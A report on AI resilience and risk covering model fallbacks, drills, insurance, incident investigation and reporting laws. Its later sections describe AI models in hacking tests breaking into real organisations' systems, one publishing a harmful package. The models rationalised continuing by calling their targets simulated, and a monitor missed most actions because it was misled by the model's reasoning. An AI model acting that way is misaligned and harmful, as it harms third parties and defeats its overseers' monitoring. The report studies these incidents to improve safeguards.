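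A rival provider may also have no equivalent model to sell. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners approved by the US government, and that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed until July. Firms could still buy GPT-5.5, so this affected only those that needed the newest capabilities. A service that cannot run adequately on the previous model is hard to back up.

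**An open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody outside the firm can switch off or change its downloaded copy, or raise the price of using it. The firm can also keep its data on its own machines. It pays no fee per request, so it may save money if its use is steady and heavy, but a firm that uses the model only in emergencies pays for machines that mostly sit idle. Giving the model a share of routine work all year can reduce that idle time and also shows that the model still works.

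Quality is less of an obstacle to switching to open-weight models than it used to be. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* compares 288 models and finds that the gap between the best open-weight and best proprietary models in decision-making and working with computers narrowed substantially between January 2023 and June 2026. In several areas of banking, open-weight models were competitive or ahead.

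Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and critics often say that relying on them is a security risk. The model might contain hidden flaws, or a hosted version might expose the firm's data. If a firm builds products around one of these models and its government later objects, removing the model could also be slow and expensive.

A bank that runs the model in-house can protect its data by disconnecting the machine from the internet, but this does not fix flaws or hidden behaviour introduced in training. A firm can remove the model more easily if it keeps it only as a backup behind a replaceable connection. However, if a government barred such models from its contracts, a defence contractor could lose its backup to a government order, which is the kind of event the backup was meant to protect against. The contractor would be safer with an open-weight model from an American or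 allied developer, even a somewhat weaker one.

People and fixed rules still work when no model is available. Rules suit narrow decisions, such as holding any payment above £5,000 to a new account, but they cannot answer a complaint letter.

An important service usually needs at least two of the four fallbacks. The building society could switch to an older model from the same provider if it lost one model, and rely on trained staff for everything else. A rival provider would be a better first choice if outages were its main worry.

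### When a fallback is fictional

Shelby's most useful rule is that a firm cannot count on a fallback unless it has the staff and money to run it. Human oversight counts as a fallback only if the firm has enough people to do the work, they can still do it without AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has closed the manual process or let it deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback fictional. The firm should then treat the AI component as irreducible, whatever its register shows.

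An organisation can lose skills without anyone deciding to get rid of them. Suppose 40 people can read payslips by hand when the software arrives, a fifth of them leave each year, and their replacements learn only to supervise the software. After three years about 20 of the original staff remain (40 × 0.8³), and they have had three years without practice. A headcount would not show the loss, because the department still has 40 people.

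Shelby sets no interval for practising. A sensible interval depends on how fast people leave and forget, so the firm can start with two exercises a year and practise more often if performance drops between them. It could also send a few cases each week to people who have not seen the model's answer. This takes some staff time but also gives an independent check on the model.

### Preparing the substitute

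To estimate how much performance a substitute would cost, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* proposes capability profiles. It sorts 452 public tests by the kind of work they exercise and links these to 38 areas of banking. Each test serves as a series of matches in which the model with the higher score wins. A match changes the ratings more if the test still separates the best models, many recent models have taken it, and the newest are among them. The final score is

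score = 50 + 10 × (model's rating − average rating) / standard deviation of ratings

Suppose a firm's main model scores 68 for customer management and 70 for compliance, and the best model from another provider scores 67 and 58. Switching would lower the score by 0.1 standard deviations for customer management and 1.2 for compliance. The firm should worry more about its compliance work, even if the two services look equally replaceable in the register.

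The method is useful for making a shortlist, because a bank may have to complete security and legal checks before it can test a model on its own data, and it cannot do that for dozens of candidates. But a gap of 12 points cannot be converted into a number of misread documents. Public tests cover only 24 of the 41 kinds of work in the scheme, and few models have results on the specialist compliance tests, so the compliance score in the example would be one of the least reliable. The paper recommends further testing on the firm's own tasks.

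For those tests, the firm needs a separate set of prompts for each substitute. Even switching between models from the same provider can cause problems. When Sonnet 5 became the default model in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Marketplaces warned of two incompatible changes and a new tokenizer. A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and a new one can produce more tokens from the same document, which can raise its cost or push it over a limit.

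The firm should also get approvals in advance. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check data-handling rules, promises to customers and any validation requirements before they reroute work. Those checks are hard to do properly in the 4 hours and 38 minutes between the letter and the cut-off.

If a model becomes unavailable during a long-running task, a substitute may be unable to pick up where it left off, because Anthropic restricts the transfer of sessions or reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones. The restriction is meant to stop rivals copying its models through their outputs. An overnight job that saves its finished results to the firm's own storage every half hour would lose at most half an hour's work.

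### Reserving capacity and choosing who decides

A substitute may work but lack the capacity the firm needs. Providers commonly limit how many requests a customer can send each minute. Suppose a firm sends 600 a minute during a three-hour peak, and its standby account allows 200. By the end of the peak, 72,000 requests are waiting (400 × 180), and the last of them will wait six hours. If 150 of the 600 are for important business services and go first, those will hardly wait at all. The firm needs to agree the order beforehand, because during an outage every department will say its own work is urgent.

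Software can switch models automatically in an outage, when speed matters and the problem is obvious, but it has to recognise the problem first. Many programs wait and retry after a temporary error, and change models only after several timeouts. Willison's request returned a "not found" code almost at once, so a program that handled only timeouts would have passed the failure on to the customer. Vercel's gateway lets customers list other models for such cases, but the gateway is then another supplier that can fail.

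A person should decide whether to switch models if the current one still answers but is getting worse, or if the substitute would change what customers receive. That person needs a deputy, the authority to spend money and a way to be reached at night. The June directive arrived at 10:21 pm London time on a Friday and Willison's access ended at 2:59 am, so a weekly committee would have met too late to respond. The person in charge should also record when each service switched and which model took over, as Greenberg Traurig recommends, because the organisation will need that record when the original model returns.

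### How prepared firms still get caught

Organisations that lose a model may all switch to the same substitute. Anthropic named Opus 4.8 as the substitute, and IsDown (2026) lists errors on that model starting four minutes after Willison lost access. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports a 42-minute incident early on 17 June, the first of three that day. Anthropic's *Opus 4.8 errors* (2026), from 20 June, was the fifth such notice in four days.

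Anthropic's notices give no cause for the errors on Opus 4.8. Extra demand from users who had moved from Fable 5 is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes a similar 43-minute incident on 6 June, before Fable 5 was on sale. Whatever the cause, a firm that had moved everything to Opus 4.8 faced disruption that week and needed a second fallback.

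An organisation may not notice when a model's answers get worse. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese essay, describes temporary declines in Opus 4.8's output from mid-June. It finds no good evidence that Anthropic had swapped in a different model under the same name, but explains that server settings, hidden instructions and the surrounding software can change what a user gets from the same model. The reported declines are one user's impressions, and running a canary set (a fixed set of test prompts) every day would have shown whether they were real.

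Automatic fallbacks make this problem worse because they switch models without interrupting work. By default, Fable 5 hands a flagged message to a weaker model. Anthropic lets users turn this off, and the conversation then pauses until someone edits the message or chooses another model. A firm should prefer the pause where a wrong answer would do more harm than a late one. If it keeps the automatic switch, it should count how often the substitute answers and set a limit. Otherwise it may be running on its fallback most of the time, as the blogger with 29 rerouted requests was.

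### A half-day drill

The drill below is for the building society's payslip reader, which has tolerances of four hours and a 5% error rate. Staff use copies of real cases so that mistakes don't affect applicants. The timings are a starting point, and a payment service would need much shorter ones.

| Time | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The drill leader blocks the main model without warning the team on duty | An alert reaches the duty manager by 09:05 |
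| 09:05 | The usual decision-maker does not answer the phone | The deputy decides to switch by 09:20 |
| 09:20 | The team moves work to the substitute model | Urgent cases are moving by 09:45 |
| 09:45 | The substitute reads 200 payslips with known answers | No more than four errors |
| 10:30 | The leader blocks the substitute as well | Staff are working by hand by 11:00 |
| 11:00 | Staff work for an hour on cases that include ten difficult payslips | At least 90% of the planned number, and nine of the ten difficult ones right |
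| 12:00 | The leader restores the connection but puts a weaker model behind it | Someone notices by 12:30 |
| 12:30 | The team returns to the real model and compares records | By 13:00, no case is missing or processed twice |

The limit of four errors in 200 is strict so that a substitute with a true error rate of 5% would pass only about 3% of the time. A substitute that matched the main model's 2% error rate would still fail 37% of the time by chance, so one that makes five or six errors should get a larger second test before anyone rejects it.

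Failure at 11:00 is the most serious result because it means the last fallback does not work. The society should update the register that day and tell the board. It should repeat the drill after any large change to either model, and sometimes start it at an inconvenient hour.

### Planning the return

Fable 5 came back with the same name, a new classifier and a different price plan. A firm should treat a returning model as a new version, widen its use in stages, starting with the canary set, and keep the substitute ready for a few weeks. On 17 July, a billing fault stopped people from selecting Fable 5, and Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5648* lists the incident as lasting 1 hour and 11 minutes.

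Some of the work done in the meantime may need correcting. If the building society had used a substitute with a 5% error rate for the 12 working days from 15 to 30 June, it would have processed 6,000 payslips and misread about 180 more than usual. It could use the log to find all 6,000 and run them through the restored model. Staff could then check every payslip on which the two models disagree, starting with those for loans the society has not yet paid out.

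## Sizing rare losses and buying insurance

A fallback costs money every year, and the loss it guards against may never happen. A firm needs to estimate that loss to decide how much to spend. It can then prepare for the loss, insure against it or accept the risk.

### Estimating a loss with almost no history

Insurers usually work from past claims. A motor insurer with a million policies can predict fairly precisely how many customers will crash next year, because the drivers and roads will be much like this year's. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no published claims history for any AI-specific policy, and two of the specialists, Armilla and AIUC, had been selling theirs for less than two policy years. Old claims would also describe much weaker systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete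 doubles about every four months.

A firm that tries to estimate rare losses by counting past events soon finds that it has too few for a precise estimate. Suppose it finds one long withdrawal of a leading model in 12 provider-years (three providers over four years). The obvious estimate is an 8% chance per provider per year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 37%.

It is more useful to describe a specific event and work out its cost. A severe but plausible scenario should state what fails, for how long, what else fails with it and what each day costs. For example, suppose a retailer loses its order-processing model for 19 days, about as long as the June 2026 suspension lasted. It normally earns $180,000 a day from those orders and would spend $20,000 a day on overtime and refunds, so it would lose $200,000 a day.

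In a reverse stress test, managers start from ruin and work out what could cause it. If the retailer has access to $3 million, it runs out of money on day 15 without the model. Its managers then look for anything that could make the model unavailable for that long, such as a government order, the provider's bankruptcy or a contract dispute. The test doesn't measure how likely these causes are, but it leads people to consider ones they would have dismissed if asked only for "realistic" scenarios.

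To estimate the probability, the retailer can ask several people who know different things, such as an engineer, a lawyer and an outside forecaster, and collect their answers before they confer. If they say 3%, 10% and 25%, the retailer should keep all three figures, because an average would hide how much they disagree.

Such judgements can be roughly accurate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that early insurers of nuclear power, who had very little data, expected one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, and that a later study found this to be of the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time had said one in 20,000 reactor-years. But reactors change slowly and the insurers had engineers inspect them, whereas a retailer cannot inspect its model provider in that way.

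### Whether to pay for a standby

The 19-day loss would cost the retailer $3.8 million. Suppose a standby arrangement with another provider costs $500,000 a year and would cut the loss to $40,000 a day, or $760,000 in total. The standby then saves $3.04 million each time the event happens, and

average yearly saving = yearly chance of the event × $3.04 million

| Yearly chance | Average yearly saving | Saving minus the cost of the standby |
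|---|---|---|
| 3% | $91,200 | −$408,800 |
| 10% | $304,000 | −$196,000 |
| 16.4% | $500,000 | 0 |
| 25% | $760,000 | +$260,000 |

At a 10% chance, the standby on average costs more than it saves. It breaks even at about 16%, so a retailer with $50 million in the bank could reasonably decline the standby unless it believed the highest of the three estimates.

The retailer with $3 million is in a different position because a 19-day loss would put it out of business, so it can't rely on average results over many years. Suppose the business is worth $20 million to its owners if it survives and nothing if it fails. Without the standby, a 19-day loss costs them $20 million instead of $3.8 million. The break-even chance drops to 2.6% ($500,000 divided by $19.24 million), so even the lowest estimate of the chance justifies the purchase. At a 10% yearly chance, the retailer would have a 65% chance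 of at least one such loss in ten years.

This argument depends on the retailer being unable to borrow. It is only $800,000 short, and a credit line agreed in advance might cover that for much less than $500,000 a year. The retailer would still lose $3.8 million, but it would stay in business.

If there is a one-in-five chance that the standby fails when needed, the break-even for the rich retailer rises from 16% to 21%. The 19-day average may also be misleading. If half of such events last three days and half last 35, the average saving is the same, but a long event costs $7 million. A firm that had set aside $5 million after studying the 19-day scenario would go bankrupt.

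### Why insurers fear a shared failure

An insurer could take on part of the loss, but it has to consider accumulation risk, which is its exposure to many customers claiming at once because of a single cause.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. Its expected payout is $10 million a year, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all customers depend on the same model and claim only when it fails, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

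The insurer has to hold enough capital to cover the bad year, and investors want a return on that capital. If they want 8% a year, claims and capital together cost about $10,800 per policy in the independent case and $89,000 in the shared one, even though the average loss per customer is $10,000 in both.

One very large claim is easier for an insurer to handle than many claims from a shared failure. An insurer that writes a single $50 million policy knows it cannot lose more than $50 million on it, and can pass some of that risk to a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers). If a shared model fails, the insurer's maximum loss depends on how many of its customers use that model, directly or through somebody else's software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed AI agents relies on the three biggest providers.

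Leung and colleagues assess whether the failure of a widely used model meets six conditions for insurability. Such a failure is random enough, and customers cannot cause it deliberately. Its probability can be partly estimated from providers' records of past incidents. But the losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear bound, and few customers would pay a premium that covered the worst case.

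Insurers cover hurricanes, which also produce many claims at once, but a hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses and its wind speed roughly indicates the damage to expect. There is no comparable measure for a faulty model update. Leung and colleagues also mention a regulator pulling a model from the market, which would affect all its users on the same day.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a new capability can change insured risks even if no model is faulty, citing Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Suppose the 1,000 policies cover hacking, and a new model doubles the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2%. The insurer cannot raise the price of policies it has already sold. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, the policies have six months left on average, and the insurer can expect an extra $5 million in claims that it never charged for.

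*Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions two features of the technology that reduce accumulation, the variety of model families within each provider and fast patching. Developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to build up claims than a toxic material that stays in buildings for decades. This limits slow-building losses, but frequent updates also create chances for a shared mistake, as when OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in 2025 and had to reverse the change a week later. Neither feature helps when a provider withdraws a model, and variety helps less if the models make correlated errors.

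### Which AI risks insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations. Cover is affirmative if the insurer names the threat or describes it clearly enough. Cover is silent if an older policy neither includes nor excludes AI, so whether a loss is covered may depend on a dispute afterwards.

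| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position found, or not applicable | 969 | – |

The affirmative policies mostly cover mistakes and legal claims, such as invented facts, copyright infringement, leaked data and a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. Policies are silent on some threats, including attacks that run up a customer's usage bill. The broadest exclusion, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats.

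The 52.7% is an upper bound because the researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they had no access to signed contracts. The figure also counts combinations, so it does not mean insurers cover about half of all AI losses. A companion study of 3,054 public incidents found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered declining accuracy, for which the study recorded no incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident.

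Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses across an insurer's customers when a model that many firms depend on fails. A single firm's claim would fall under silent cover at best, so the wording of its ordinary cyber policy matters a great deal.

### What a policy would pay for the 19 days

The relevant part of a cyber policy is dependent business interruption, which the broker Ryan Specialty describes as cover for lost income or extra expense after a disruption at a supplier. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, most standalone cyber policies paid for a supplier's failure only if it involved a security breach. Some insurers have since added cover for ordinary system failures.

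Tokio Marine HCC's (2026) specimen policy for UK customers, dated January 2026, covers an unplanned outage or degradation at a supplier if the direct cause is an attack, accidental damage to equipment or data media, or the supplier's mistake in running its systems. Cloud services count as suppliers, so a model that a firm uses over the internet probably does too. The policy pays for lost net profit and for some extra spending that reduces the loss.

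Its terms give very different results for the retailer's 19 days, depending on the cause:

| Why the model is unavailable or unreliable | Likely result under this wording |
|---|---|
| An attack on the provider | Pays after a waiting period, up to the limit |
| The provider's mistake in running its systems | Pays after a waiting period, up to the limit |
| A government order to the provider | Probably pays nothing |
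| Planned retirement of the model | Pays nothing |
| Wrong answers while the service keeps running | Probably pays nothing unless the retailer's business actually stops |

A government order is not among the listed causes, and the policy separately excludes losses from the enforcement of any law by an authority in a jurisdiction relevant to the customer's business. A court might read that exclusion more narrowly, but the retailer would still have to show that the order was an accident, an attack or a mistake. Tokio Marine HCC also excludes regional or wider failures of internet infrastructure, which could lead to a dispute if the outage began at a network company. If the model is built into software the retailer bought, the failed company may be a supplier's supplier, which the wording does not clearly include.

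Insurance limits can be much lower for interruptions caused by a supplier than for those caused by a firm's own systems. The British Kendo Association's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026) lists a limit of £500,000 for interruptions from its own systems but only £100,000 for those from a supplier, with a waiting period of eight hours. A large company could negotiate better terms than a small customer like a sports association.

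Suppose the retailer has a $5 million policy with the same proportions, so its limit for suppliers is $1 million. If an attack on the provider causes a 19-day outage, the eight-hour waiting period takes only about $67,000 off the claim, but the limit means that the insurer pays $1 million and the retailer bears $2.8 million. Although that is just within the retailer's $3 million, the insurer will probably pay weeks or months later, so the retailer still runs out of cash on day 15.

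With the standby, the loss is $760,000, and the insurer could pay about $747,000 of it, so the two purchases work well together. The standby also works for a government order, provided the order does not apply to the second provider. If only half of the 10% yearly chance comes from causes the policy covers, the $1 million of insurance pays out an average of $50,000 a year, and the retailer should expect to pay somewhat more than that for it.

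A policy may also contain an AI exclusion. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt one, although some have not put it into effect. Many of these exclusions would not affect the retailer's claim. The law firm Fenwick explains that the standard US exclusion introduced in January 2026 applies to general liability policies and removes cover for injury, property damage and similar harm arising from generative AI. Those policies would not normally pay for the retailer's lost profit anyway. A broad exclusion in the retailer's cyber policy is the danger, because Phillips warns that the insurer could dispute a claim simply because an AI tool was involved.

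Some insurers advertise cover with no AI exclusions. Coalition's *AI Coverage* does so, and gives the outage of an AI customer-service tool as an example of business interruption it covers. The example is an ordinary outage, so it does not show whether the policy would cover losses if a government or the provider withdrew the model. Coalition also says the page does not guarantee cover.

Caps on cover are also becoming more common. Life Insurance International reports that QBE has introduced lower limits for incidents in which criminals break into a company's AI model to avoid usage charges. Policies written specifically for AI had limits of up to $50 million by July 2026, which is plenty for the retailer but not for a large bank.

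Before buying insurance, the retailer should put its 19-day scenario to its broker once for each cause in the table and ask for written answers. It should also check that it could prove a claim. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that warns that ordinary computer logs may not show what happened in an AI incident, and advises firms to keep records of prompts, responses and the actions that models take.

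### Whether insurance makes AI safer

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers can make AI safer because they lose money when it fails. An insurer can refuse customers without basic safeguards, test their systems several times a year and charge less for the safer ones. A simplified version of its pricing formula is

premium = chance of failure per task × cost of a failure × number of tasks / (1 − profit margin)

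Suppose a firm's AI agent fails in three of every 10,000 test tasks, each failure costs $500 and the firm runs 100,000 tasks a year. The expected annual loss is $15,000, and if the insurer's margin is 25% of the premium, the premium is $20,000. A safeguard that halves the failures saves the firm $10,000 a year in premiums, so it is worth buying for less than that a year, even without counting other benefits. Estimating losses from tests of the current system partly makes up for the missing claims data.

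Insurers have helped to prevent rare losses before. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers of American anaesthetists began to share their claims with the profession, which used them to write safer procedures. Doctors who adopted these procedures paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although the insurers were only part of the reason.

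Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cyber insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses, and scholars generally doubt that it has improved security much. In a German survey, losses to insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economry rose by 250%. Insurers may have improved their customers' security, or they may have chosen customers who were already careful. The paper's lead author also works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and the accompanying safety standard.

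The pricing argument is fairly convincing for frequent, moderate losses, where tests can measure the failure rate and the customer can do something about it. It is much weaker for the loss of a widely used model, partly because a retailer cannot make its provider more reliable to earn a discount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers, and an insurer gains nothing by making an excluded event rarer. An insurer that covered customers' interruptions might still reward them for having a tested backup. S&P Global reports that at least one insurer, Testudo, already considers a customer's model provider when it sets a price.

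Leung and colleagues consider other ways the excluded losses could be covered: insurance pools owned by the firms that need cover, bonds whose investors lose money if a defined disaster happens, and government guarantees like the one for terrorism in the United States. They expect pools to come first and government help last, because no AI failure has yet been bad enough to prompt government action.

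Bonds need a trigger that everyone can observe, such as a leading model being unavailable for 72 hours. A firm that had switched easily to another model would then receive money it did not need, while a firm that had acted for a month on wrong answers from a working model would receive nothing.

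## Reporting, investigation and regulation after an event

Whether or not an insurer pays, somebody has to stop the harm, find out what happened and tell the people entitled to know. A firm without a plan for this can easily take these steps in the wrong order, for instance by reinstalling a faulty system before anyone has copied its settings.

### The order of work

Suppose an insurer discovers at nine on a Monday morning that its claims model has been approving payments it should have passed to a person. The work then runs roughly as follows:

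1. Contain the harm. The insurer removes the model's permission to make payments and moves claims to the fallback.
2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, prompts, settings and exact model version, and ask the provider in writing to keep its own records.
3. Notify the regulator, the firm's own insurer and any customers who need to protect themselves.
4. Find the cause.
5. Correct the cause, and then the claims that the model got wrong.
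6. Disclose what happened, including what the firm still doesn't know.
7. Change the plan so that staff would catch the same fault sooner.

The first two steps can conflict. Copying everything might take an afternoon, during which the model would keep paying bad claims. Removing one permission takes a minute, stops the payments and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Switching to a newer version of the model would also stop the payments, but it might erase the settings that caused them.

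Organisations can contain an incident quickly once they notice it, but noticing it often takes much longer. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that AI agents in its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

### Why AI cases are hard to investigate

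Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same claim can produce different answers on different runs. Shelby points out that this frustrates the reproducibility on which incident investigations depend. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the number of reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If a fault appears in 2% of runs, an investigator needs 149 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An investigator who does only ten has an 82% chance of missing it, and may conclude that the model did not cause the event.

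Investigators can also use the variation to test what caused a mistake. In a method called resampling, they restart the model many times from the point just before the mistake, with and without one change. Suppose the insurer suspects that a misleading letter in the claim file caused the bad payment. If the model approves the payment in 30 of 100 reruns with the letter and 5 of 100 without it, the letter very probably matters. Ten reruns of each would give only weak evidence. If the model approved the payment in three of those 20 reruns, all three would be in the group with the letter about one time in ten even if the letter made no difference.

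Resampling requires access to the same version of the model, which the provider may change or retire. The provider may also hold the only record of what its filters did to a request, and may not keep it for long. Anthropic stores Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, so an insurer that takes six weeks to ask for them may be too late.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider split in knowledge. Developers know about their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, while customers know how they will use them but may not know the limitations. Companies keep some of this knowledge confidential, and nobody knows about some faults because they appear only when two companies' products interact.

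A contract can help an organisation learn what the provider knows about an incident. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to oblige the supplier to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. Firms outside finance can ask for the same term.

When asked why it did something, a model will usually give a plausible answer, but Reed and colleagues warn that this explanation may have no connection to the truth. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026.

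### Four break-ins during safety tests

In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had supplied all the tests involved. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden text. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions, which is normal in tests of this kind.

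| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped its hacking tests |
| 24 July | It identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations |
| 30 July | It published its first account |
| August | It found a fourth incident, from January |
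| 31 August | It published its corrective measures |
| 9 September | It disclosed the fourth incident and published an assessment of the models' behaviour |

Anthropic published the incidents six days after finding them, but it had taken about seven months to find the earliest one. The two organisations it reached first had not noticed anything. Anthropic could look back because it had kept the transcripts, whereas a firm that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had no logs left from January.

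The first search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to look for them, and found the rest only while gathering material for METR, which was going to review the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

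### How the judgement changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were simulated, and the newest of the three had stopped once it identified its target as real. The company expressed cautious optimism.

By September, Anthropic had revised its view. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies two faults in the models' behaviour. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Much of the new evidence came from resampling.

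Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make a simulation less believable, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In most resampled runs, the internal research model that had stopped on its own continued the attack, so the good outcome in July may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

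Anthropic was in a hurry to disclose, and concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what the models wrote. An organisation in the same position can publish the facts early, including who is affected, and explain them after it has done the experiments.

The September judgement is more convincing because it rests on experiments, but it is still a developer's assessment of its own models. Anthropic describes its severity ratings as subjective, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. Its agreement with METR provides for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially lasting eight weeks, and allows employees to share confidential information. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*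 (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff.

### Causes and corrections

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but one decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. The company had trained two versions and given only one of them practice in accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. It chose the other version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this serious.

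Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the corrections, including a new classifier that monitors for models probing the boundaries of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must keep hacking tests off the internet by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target will often look for another way to finish.

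One of the new rules is useful to any organisation that writes instructions for a model. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement about access becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. An insurer that uses one model to check another should therefore try withholding the checked model's reasoning from the checker.

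### The same fault at Meta and Google

Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which it also used for testing, and promised a report when its investigation was complete.

On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular ran this test too, and that the same problems caused the other developers' incidents. Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July and has since fixed the known faults.

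An error by one testing company caused these incidents. Anthropic, Meta and Google compete with one another, but all three relied on that company. A register of suppliers that listed only models and cloud hosts would not have included it.

Google said the break-ins did no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Gemini had stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies. That counts in its favour, but Anthropic had been similarly reassured by its research model in July, before the reruns. Three runs that ended well are weak evidence of how Gemini would usually behave.

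### Who must report, and how quickly

Reporting laws differ mainly in who they apply to. Those for AI developers focus on physical harm and catastrophe, while the one for financial firms mostly covers interrupted services and lost data.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | December 2027 or August 2028 |
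| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office | The same kinds of harm | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control of it; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
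| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their supervisor | A technology incident that affects critical services and either involves malicious access or passes two set thresholds, such as two hours of downtime or 10% of clients | First report within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it | January 2025 |

The European Commission published draft guidance on the high-risk rules in September 2025, when it still expected them to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU then amended the Act and postponed those rules. The reporting duty will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and sends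 some incident reports to that office.

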